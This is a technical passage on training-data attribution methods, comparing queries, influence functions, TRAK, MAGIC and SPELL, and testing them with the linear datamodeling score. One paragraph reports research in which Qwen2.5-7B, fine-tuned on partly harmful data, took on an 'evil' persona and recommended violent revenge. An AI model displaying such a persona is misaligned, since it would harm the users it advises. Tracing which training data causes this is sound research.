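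*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses the term "low-loss penalty" for the tendency of gradient-based methods to rate confidently predicted training examples as uninfluential. One remedy is cosine similarity, which scales all the gradients to length one. Scaling only the query gradient can't change the ranking of training examples at a single checkpoint, but it can over several, because checkpoints where the query's loss is low no longer count for less. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) gives this as a reason for scaling the query gradient.

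### Choosing a query by purpose

The loss is the right query for explaining a loss curve, because its changes are in the same units as the curve, but it can be misleading for rare failures. When A's logit rises from 4.6 to 5, the probability of a wrong answer falls from 1.0% to 0.67%. In a million similar questions, that would be about 3,300 fewer mistakes, a reduction of a third. The loss change of −0.004 makes this improvement look negligible, while the logit change of +0.4 does not. For someone who reads only a few answers, though, the logit change exaggerates the improvement, since the model was nearly always right before the step.

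Probability is easy to understand, but its slope with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is small when p is near 0 or 1. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01, the slope is about 0.01, while the slope of the loss is −0.99. A probability query can therefore miss early progress on something the model still gets wrong.

Some behaviours can't be captured by a single answer. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) instead use the activation of a concept, such as an "evil" persona, as the query, measured along a direction in one layer's activations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half of the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice and insecure code, and scored the training examples with influence functions. Replacing the loss query with the concept query barely increased the computing time but changed the scores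 considerably. Except on the medical data, the two sets of scores had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45.

In one case, the fine-tuned model recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. The loss query retrieved training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while the concept query retrieved data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Kowal and colleagues prefer the concept query's results because they match the trait. But the loss query is meant to find the data that made this exact text likely, and much of the text was about law and commerce, so its results may be reasonable for that purpose.

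They also report that the top score for the concept query was nearly 2,000 times the top score for the loss query. This ratio means little because the concept score measures a change in activation and the loss score measures a change in loss. The same caution applies when comparing Eichin and colleagues' exact scores, which also cover both losses and activations.

### What an average hides

An average query gives only the net change, so opposite changes in individual examples can cancel. If two examples both have a probability of 0.5 and an update moves their logits by +0.1 and −0.1, their losses change by −0.049 and +0.051, but the average loss rises by only 0.001.

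Averaging the query gradients first replaces many inner products with one and gives exactly the same total, but it discards the individual changes. Measuring forgetting, or the effect on one group of users, requires a separate query for each example or group. Adding up the absolute values of the individual changes shows that opposite changes occurred, but not which examples improved.

Averaging can also hide information within a single document. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned each fact only from known documents, so they could check whether an attribution method ranked those documents highest. One test used 50 facts, with 50 documents for each fact and an equal number of distractors that imitated the wording of the questions.

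| How they scored a document | Share of the right documents in the top 50 |
|---|---|
| Loss gradients, all tokens | 0.01 |
| Loss gradients, top 10 tokens | 0.30 |
| Log-odds gradients, all tokens | 0.35 |
| Log-odds gradients, top 10 tokens | 1.00 |

A random ranking of these 5,000 documents would also score 0.01. The fine-tuned model is highly confident in its predictions of the tokens that state a fact, so their loss gradients are tiny, and averaging mixes their remaining signal with that of every other token. Log-odds gradients restore the size of these gradients, and keeping only the top ten removes most of the other tokens.

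The whole improvement comes from changing the gradients of the training documents' tokens. Each question has a one-token answer, so switching the query from loss to log-odds multiplies every document's score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. Changing the token gradients does alter the ranking, but the scores then no longer measure each document's share of a real training step. They estimate something closer to how strongly a token would push the model if the model hadn't yet learned it.

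This is probably an advantage for finding the source of a fact. However, the test measures whether a document states the fact, and a keyword search also did well because the invented function names made the documents easy to find.

### Splitting by parameter and by direction

In the logistic example, the average loss rises by 0.023 and its gradient is q = (−0.005, −0.25). Splitting the rise by parameter gives −0.002 and +0.025, while splitting it along the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 gives −0.038 and +0.061. Both splits have the same total, but the part that lowers the loss is 19 times as large in the second.

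The extra size comes from movements that cancel. The diagonals divide the update into (0.15, 0.15) and (0.25, −0.25). The first part alone would raise B's logit by 0.15, and the second alone would lower it by 0.25. B's logit changed by only −0.1 overall, but the split counts both movements.

The part of −0.038 is still close to the actual effect of the movement along (1, 1)/√2. If someone undid that movement and kept the rest of the update, the average loss would be 0.041 higher. So the movement helped, given the rest of the update. It's also true that the first parameter helped by only 0.002. These two claims concern overlapping movements, so their amounts can't be added together or treated as competing shares of the credit.

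How large can a part be? For any direction u of length one, the part ⟨u, q⟩⟨u, Δθ⟩ lies between

½(⟨q, Δθ⟩ − ‖q‖‖Δθ‖) and ½(⟨q, Δθ⟩ + ‖q‖‖Δθ‖)

In the example, these limits are −0.040 and +0.063, and the diagonals happen to be close to them. The parts can be much larger relative to the total when the update and the query gradient are nearly perpendicular. Nadaf's first step on insecure code had an average cosine of 0.019 with the gradient of the misalignment margin. At that cosine, the part along a single direction can be up to 27 times as large as the total.

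We can also choose a direction that accounts for the whole change. If the first basis direction is parallel to the update, its part is +0.023 in this example, and the part for every perpendicular direction is zero. This works for any update, so we learn nothing about the model from the fact that one direction accounts for the whole change.

Claims about what share of directions helped, or which helped most, therefore need a basis chosen independently of the result. Layers and attention heads are reasonable units because researchers can freeze or replace them. Directions found by an algorithm need to be compared with random ones. Kangaslahti and colleagues made this comparison for arithmetic but not for English.

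Changing the units of a parameter has a milder effect. Suppose the model stored twice its second parameter and halved the matching input, so that its logits stayed the same. The same update would then be −0.2 and the slope −0.125, but their product would still be +0.025. Lan and colleagues see this kind of stability as an advantage over parameter movement and Fisher information, which depend heavily on how the network is parameterised. In one of their examples, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the loss unchanged but changes each layer's Fisher information.

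Splits along other directions are less stable. In the new units, the parts along the two diagonals are −0.013 and +0.036 instead of −0.038 and +0.061. The vector (1, 1)/√2 now corresponds to a different combination of the original parameters, and directions that are perpendicular in one set of units may not be in the other. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) traces this dependence on coordinates to an unstated assumption about how to measure lengths and angles. Stating the rule for measuring them and converting it along with the coordinates gives the same result in both sets of units.

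### Movement is not an effect on behaviour

The inner product of the update with a basis direction, ⟨u, Δθ⟩, measures only how far the parameters moved along that direction. Here, they moved 0.21 along (1, 1)/√2 and 0.35 along (1, −1)/√2. These numbers are the same for A, B and every other example.

Behaviour enters only through the query gradient. The same movement of 0.35 lowers A's loss by 0.002 and raises B's by 0.125.

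Lan and colleagues interpreted their synchronised peaks in learning using the fact that parameter movement is the same for all image classes. That movement can't by itself explain why different classes peaked at different steps.

Some fast methods leave out the training update. Kowal and colleagues tested one, the vector filter, which takes the inner product of a training text's activation with the concept direction. It computes no gradients and was about 20 times faster than influence functions. But they point out that it gives high scores to text resembling what the model already writes, and training on such text would change the model little. The filter is useful for screening data for a concept, but it doesn't estimate how much the data would change the model.

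### Before, after or along the step

The logit of the logistic model is linear in the parameters, so its gradient is the same throughout the step. The gradient of the loss changes during the step, so it matters where one measures that gradient.

| Query gradient measured | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | −0.0040 | +0.0500 |
| After the step | −0.0027 | +0.0525 |
| Averaged along the step | −0.0033 | +0.0512 |

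Only the last row gives the true changes. When the loss curves upwards, the gradient before a step overstates decreases in the loss and understates increases, while the gradient after the step does the reverse.

The differences are small here but can become large between distant checkpoints. Suppose an example's logit rises from 0 to 4.6 between two checkpoints, and its loss falls by 0.68. The gradient at the earlier checkpoint predicts a fall of 2.3, while the gradient at the later one predicts 0.046, which misses 93% of the actual fall. TracInCP has this weakness for any example learned quickly between checkpoints.

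The gradient before the step is still the right one for a forecast, since it's the only one available before the model is updated. Collaborative Parameter Learning uses it this way to decide which parameters to freeze. The gradient after the step measures how the model's behaviour on the query would change with the next small change to the parameters.

### Where the preconditioner belongs

The recorded update already includes Adam's scaling, so the inner product ⟨q, Δθ⟩ needs no further correction. Only a split by training example must account for the scaling.

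Influence functions instead estimate how the query would change if one training example had slightly more weight and training settled at a new minimum. They use the inverse Hessian as a preconditioner because the same gradient moves the minimum further in directions with low curvature, and the inverse Hessian scales those directions up.

Placing the inverse Hessian of the average loss between the two gradients partly offsets the low-loss penalty. In the logistic example, the inner product of B's loss gradient with itself is about 2,500 times as large as A's. With the inverse Hessian, it is only about 100 times as large, because the loss is much flatter along the first parameter. Calculating the Hessian takes a lot of computation, so some methods replace it with the identity matrix, which Kowal and colleagues say has had mixed results.

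Applying a preconditioner to the recorded update would be a mistake. The average loss has curvatures of about 0.0049 and 0.125 along the two parameters. Dividing the parts of −0.002 and +0.025 by these curvatures gives −0.40 and +0.20, which add up to −0.20. The negative sum would imply that the loss fell, but it rose.

A preconditioner is also closely related to a choice of basis. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) shows that changing the parametrisation gives the same gradient as keeping it and changing the inner product. Scaling the gradients can therefore change which directions look important, just as changing the units of the parameters can.

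### Matching the query and split to the question

The table lists common questions about an update with a suitable query and split for each.

| Question | Suitable query | Suitable split | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model improve overall? | Average loss | Training step | A small net change means that little happened |
| Why did the loss on this example fall? | Loss on the example, with a path-averaged gradient | Training example and step | A tiny gradient at the end of training means that the data had no influence |
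| Why does the model prefer this answer? | Log-odds, or the difference between two logits | Training example | A large change in the query means a visible change in the answers |
| Which documents taught this fact? | Log-odds, with log-odds gradients for the documents too | Token, then document | The scores are shares of the actual change |
| Did a trait become stronger? | Activation of a concept direction | Training example | The scores are comparable with scores for a loss |
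| Which groups of examples changed together? | Loss on each example separately | Basis direction, compared with random directions | The direction with the largest part caused the learning |
| Which part of the network did the change pass through? | The behaviour in question | Layer or attention head | The layer with the largest part stores the behaviour |
| How far did the parameters move? | None | Parameter or basis direction | A large movement means a large effect |

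## Do the scores predict what different training would have done?

An inner-product score measures how much a training example changed a behaviour in the actual training run, but people often want to know how the model would have behaved without that example. The two answers can be completely different, even for a model with one parameter.

Suppose the training set contains two copies of an example, and that the example and the query both have the loss ½(θ − 1)² again. θ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 1. The step on the first copy moves θ to 1 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0. The slope is now zero, so the step on the second copy leaves θ unchanged. An exact account of this run therefore gives all the credit to the first copy.

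If we remove the first copy and retrain, θ is 0 instead of 1 when training reaches the second copy. The update on the second copy then moves θ from 0 to 1, so the final model is the same. Removing only the second copy doesn't change the final model either. Removing both copies leaves the loss at 0.5.

| Way of assigning credit | First copy | Second copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in loss during the actual run | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
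| Final loss with the copy minus final loss without it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The Shapley value averages the effect of adding a copy when the other copy is present and when it is absent. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* notes that related training examples often have a much larger effect as a group than the sum of their individual effects. The second row is an extreme case of this.

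The choice between these rows can affect who gets paid. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (Ma and Nyarko, 2025) proposes using attribution to pay the publishers whose texts a language model learned from. If two publishers supplied the same article, neither might be paid under the removal rule, the one whose copy came first might be paid under an account of the run, and the two would split the money under the Shapley value.

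### Why removal has a different effect

Removing an example changes the parameters at the start of the next step. This changes the next gradient, which changes the step after that, and so on to the end of training. Suppose that the removal shifts the parameters by a small vector δ. After one more step of plain gradient descent, the shift is approximately

(I − ηH)δ

where H is the Hessian of the loss used in that step and I is the identity matrix. With one parameter, each step multiplies the shift by 1 minus the learning rate times the curvature. In the example this factor is 1 − 1 = 0, so the step on the second copy erases any trace of whether the first was there. With a curvature of 0.1, 90% of the shift would survive each step. With negative curvature, the shift would grow.

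An inner-product score includes none of these factors, because it measures a step's effect only at the moment the step happens.

### Influence functions

Influence functions take later training into account by assuming that it always ends at a minimum of the average loss. At the minimum, the average gradient is zero. Giving example k a little extra weight ε adds εgₖ to that gradient, and the parameters have to move by about −εH⁻¹gₖ to bring it back to zero. Removing one of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n, so

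change in the query after removing k ≈ (1/n) ⟨q, H⁻¹gₖ⟩

Both gradients come from the finished model, and H is now the Hessian of the average loss. If the query is a loss, a positive value means the example helped, because removing it raises that loss.

Ma and Nyarko show how the inverse Hessian stands in for the later steps. If an example has slightly more weight, it gives the parameters an extra push at every step, and each later step multiplies the earlier pushes by I − ηH. The pushes add up to

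η(I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …) = H⁻¹

times the example's gradient and its extra weight, with a minus sign. With a learning rate of 1 and a curvature of 0.5, for instance, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, which is 1/0.5.

The sum converges only if the curvature is positive in every direction and the learning rate is small enough. Deep networks often have directions of negative curvature, so researchers usually add a constant to all the curvatures. The formula also assumes that the curvature stays the same and that training continues until the parameters stop changing. These assumptions suit linear models much better than neural networks. The full Hessian is also too large to compute for most networks.

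### TRAK: influence functions on projected gradients

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, avoid the large Hessian by replacing the network with a logistic regression. Close to its final parameters, a network's logit is roughly linear in the parameters, and the prediction gradient plays the role that the input plays in logistic regression. TRAK calculates this gradient for every example and shortens it by random projection. For a classifier with two classes and a training example k with label 1, the score is essentially

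φᵀ(ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹φₖ × (1 − pₖ)

Here φ and φₖ are the shortened gradients of the test and training examples, and pₖ is the probability the model gives example k's label. Φ stacks the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and R weights each by p(1 − p). The middle factor is the inverse Hessian of the logistic regression, so this is an influence function with a logit as the query. The full formula also corrects for examples that strongly affect their own predictions.

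If the projection leaves 1,000 numbers per gradient, the matrix to invert has only a million entries. TRAK then averages the results over several trained models to reduce the effect of randomness in training, as Barez and colleagues explain. This requires training each model and then computing its gradient on every training example.

TRAK therefore adds curvature to the plain inner product but ignores the order of the training steps. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that TRAK's approximations introduce large errors into the scores, although it can still separate examples with large influence from those with little.

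### Differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* drops the assumption that training ends at a minimum. Each training example gets a weight, which is 1 if the example is in the data and 0 if it isn't. The final value of the query is then a function of all the weights, and its gradient with respect to them is the metagradient. For plain SGD, the calculation goes backwards through training:

1. Calculate the query gradient at the final parameters and call it Δ.
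2. For each example in the last batch, record −(η/n)⟨Δ, gₖ⟩, where n is the batch size and gₖ is the example's loss gradient at the start of that step.
3. Replace Δ with (I − ηH)Δ, using that batch's Hessian, and repeat from the previous step.

Each recorded score is still an inner product of a query gradient and a training gradient. But the query gradient is propagated back through all the later training steps, so it accounts for how those steps alter the effect of a change in the parameters. For Adam, the method also tracks the running averages m and v, so it includes each example's effect on the scaling of the updates, which ExPLAIND treats as fixed.

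With the two copies and a learning rate of 0.5, θ ends at 0.75 and Δ is −0.25. The second copy had a gradient of −0.5, so its score is −0.5 × (−0.25) × (−0.5), or about −0.063. Going back one step halves Δ to −0.125. The first copy had a gradient of −1, so its score is also about −0.063. The two scores are now equal, as they should be, because removing either copy leaves θ at 0.5.

But removing one copy actually raises the loss by 0.094, and removing both raises it by 0.469, while the two scores together predict 0.125. The metagradient is exact only for tiny changes in the examples' weights, and removing an example changes its weight from 1 to 0.

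Going backwards requires the parameters from every step, which would take too much storage. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose training data for imitation learning, describes how to avoid this by saving a few checkpoints and rerunning the steps between them when needed. In practice, one query takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a small image classifier, a query took 15 minutes on one GPU. *MAGIC* estimates that TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions were 20 to 100 times slower for a single query, but their running time hardly grows with the number of queries, whereas MAGIC has to start again for each one.

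MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the metagradient. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to begin the attribution after the first few hundred steps, but the examples in those steps then get no scores.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPELL, a method that reduces the computation needed to score many queries. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can process a weighted mixture of query gradients and return the same mixture of their scores. For 500 queries, SPELL might compute scores for 50 mixtures and estimate each query's scores from them. Each mixture needs an additional forward calculation, but the number of passes no longer depends on the number of queries.

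### The linear datamodeling score

To test these methods as predictors, researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data. For each subset, they add up the scores of the removed examples (or of those that remain) to predict how the model's output on a query will change. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, averaged over the queries. A score of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they match no better than chance.

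Suppose a method predicts that removing three subsets will raise the loss by 0.4, 0.1 and −0.1, and the real changes are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The LDS is 1 because the predictions are in the right order, although the first two are far too large and the third has the wrong sign. As *RL-IF* (2026) observes, the LDS also assumes that the effects of examples roughly add up, so a method can't score higher by accounting for the fact that two copies of an example can replace each other.

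The most direct way to get good predictions is to fit the scores to retrained models by linear regression, as Ilyas and colleagues did in 2022 with datamodels. This works well but can require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. According to Park and colleagues, TRAK can match the LDS of datamodels on an image task and a language task with 100 to 1,000 times less computing, and it predicts much better than TracIn at a similar speed.

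An LDS also depends on what stays fixed during retraining. If every retrained model has a new random seed, some of the variation in outputs comes from the seed, and the best possible prediction is an average over seeds. *MAGIC* fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so its LDS measures how well the scores predict what one particular run would have produced with some examples missing.

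Under those conditions, with 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while the existing methods were no better than chance. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because TRAK averages over models and isn't designed to predict a single run.

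Chen and colleagues tested MAGIC and SPELL on the same 500 queries, using 300 retrained models for each share of data removed. The image model was again a ResNet-9. The language model had 92 million parameters and was fine-tuned on short children's stories.

| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | TinyStories, 1% removed | TinyStories, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
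| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Random mixtures | 50 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

SPELL reaches over a third of MAGIC's LDS with a tenth of the backward passes. The drop for CIFAR-10 when more data is removed fits the two-copy calculation, in which the error grew as the removal got larger.

MAGE, a second method from the same paper, shows that estimating the scores more closely does not guarantee good predictions. With 50 passes on CIFAR-10, its error in reproducing MAGIC's full table of scores was 49%, compared with 84% for SPELL, but its LDS was only 0.24. MAGE concentrates on the queries with the largest scores, while the LDS counts every query equally.

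### Long runs and new seeds

Following every later step becomes harder as training gets longer. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried to apply MAGIC to all 30,518 training steps of an 86-million-parameter language model, trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic problems. The backward-moving gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, enough to multiply it by at least 10⁵² over the whole run. The common 32-bit format can hold numbers only up to about 3 × 10³⁸, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the gradient's size prevented the overflow, but the LDS was then only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, neither clearly different from chance.

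The scores predicted much better over short stretches of training. The researchers started from saved checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model, trained for 100 more steps and attributed only those steps. They did this for four windows, ranging from before the model could do the arithmetic to when it could do most of it, and the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. On the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 with a window of 400 steps, though the batches were also smaller. Deng and colleagues likewise conclude that the learning rate and the length of the run determine the errors that remain once a method models the optimizer correctly.

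On the same retrained models, the plain inner product of gradients at a single checkpoint had an LDS near zero. This is strong evidence that it poorly predicts the effect of removing examples, even over a short period. It is weaker evidence against a method that fully accounts for each step, since a single checkpoint leaves out the timing of the examples and the optimizer's scaling.

Even accurate scores for one run barely predicted the scores for another. When Lee and colleagues trained on the same blocks of text with a different seed, batch size or optimizer, the rank correlations between the old and new scores were between −0.01 and 0.09. But the type of data that had extreme scores did carry over. Worked examples of arithmetic were more than twice as common as expected among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

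The worked examples' scores averaged close to zero, yet when the researchers removed all of these examples and continued training for eight passes through the data, the model solved none of the 200 test problems. It solved 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. The worked examples shared the test's format, so the model may have needed them for the format as well as the arithmetic. Either way, adding up scores from a 100-step window did not predict the effect of removing a whole type of data.

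### ExPLAIND's own test

Eichin and colleagues used the LDS to test whether their exact scores also predict the effect of training on different data. They summed each training example's scores over all parameters and steps, then added these totals across a subset of examples to predict the output of a model trained on that subset.

For the ResNet that distinguishes cats from dogs, retrained on random halves of the data, ExPLAIND had an LDS of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for both TracIn and a single-model version of TRAK. The difference is too small to matter, and all three were barely better than chance. The MNIST test used models retrained on 1,000 random subsets at each of several sizes. ExPLAIND was close to TracIn, and TRAK was better than both except when only one example was missing, where ExPLAIND did best. That lead may not mean much, because in Ma and Nyarko's test on another small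 MNIST network, even the best methods had a correlation of only about 0.02 with the effects of removing single examples.

The low numbers seem typical of the cats-and-dogs task. *Traceprop* (2026) reports an LDS of 0.029 for TRAK with five checkpoints on the same kind of network and data. Removing half the data is also a far larger change than the 1% in MAGIC's best results.

Eichin and colleagues respond that the LDS measures the effect of data on an average training run, while their scores describe one specific run. This objection is fair when the test uses new seeds, but it explains only part of the gap. The two-copy example involves no randomness, yet the exact account still fails to predict what happens when either copy is missing. MAGIC also describes a specific run, and it predicts removals well because it follows the later steps.

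Results from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of its own actions, fit this explanation. In two simulated movement tasks, *RL-IF* found that methods that follow an example's later effects had a much higher LDS than TracIn. Later effects may matter even more in reinforcement learning, because a changed model also collects different data.

### Questions about the run that took place

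A low LDS is therefore a good reason not to use path-based scores to decide which data to delete, but it isn't evidence that the scores misdescribe the run. If the loss jumped at step 12,000, an engineer may want to know which examples in that batch pushed it up. The answer doesn't depend on whether another batch would have caused a similar jump later. The engineer also needs the examples' contributions to add up to the jump, and removal effects generally don't add up this way, as in the example of the two copies.

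A suitable test should restore the parameters and optimizer state saved before a step, repeat that step without one example's part of the update, and measure the query before any later steps. In the earlier model f(x) = θ²x, examples A and B moved θ from 1 to 1.3, and A's score for x = 3 was 1.38. Leaving out A's part lowers the output by 1.44 compared with the full update, while A's part alone would have raised it by 1.32. The score is halfway between the two. A score far outside that range would point to an error that a check of the total could miss.

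Some evidence suggests that inner products pass tests of this kind. In *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained two language models, of about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, for a single step on one training example at a time. They counted how many of 100 test answers became more likely and compared the counts with inner products of the gradients. The rank correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.88 across four kinds of training data. Perfect agreement was unlikely because a count ignores the size of each change.

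To predict a new run, it makes more sense to average the scores over several runs than to rely on one. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) averages TracIn's scores over ten runs of a language model. But averaging can't restore the later effects, because all the scores leave them out. Measuring how much these effects matter would require path-based scores and metagradients for the same short window, with Adam's scaling in both. Lee and colleagues' windows would be a good place to try this, since their metagradients already predict retraining well there.
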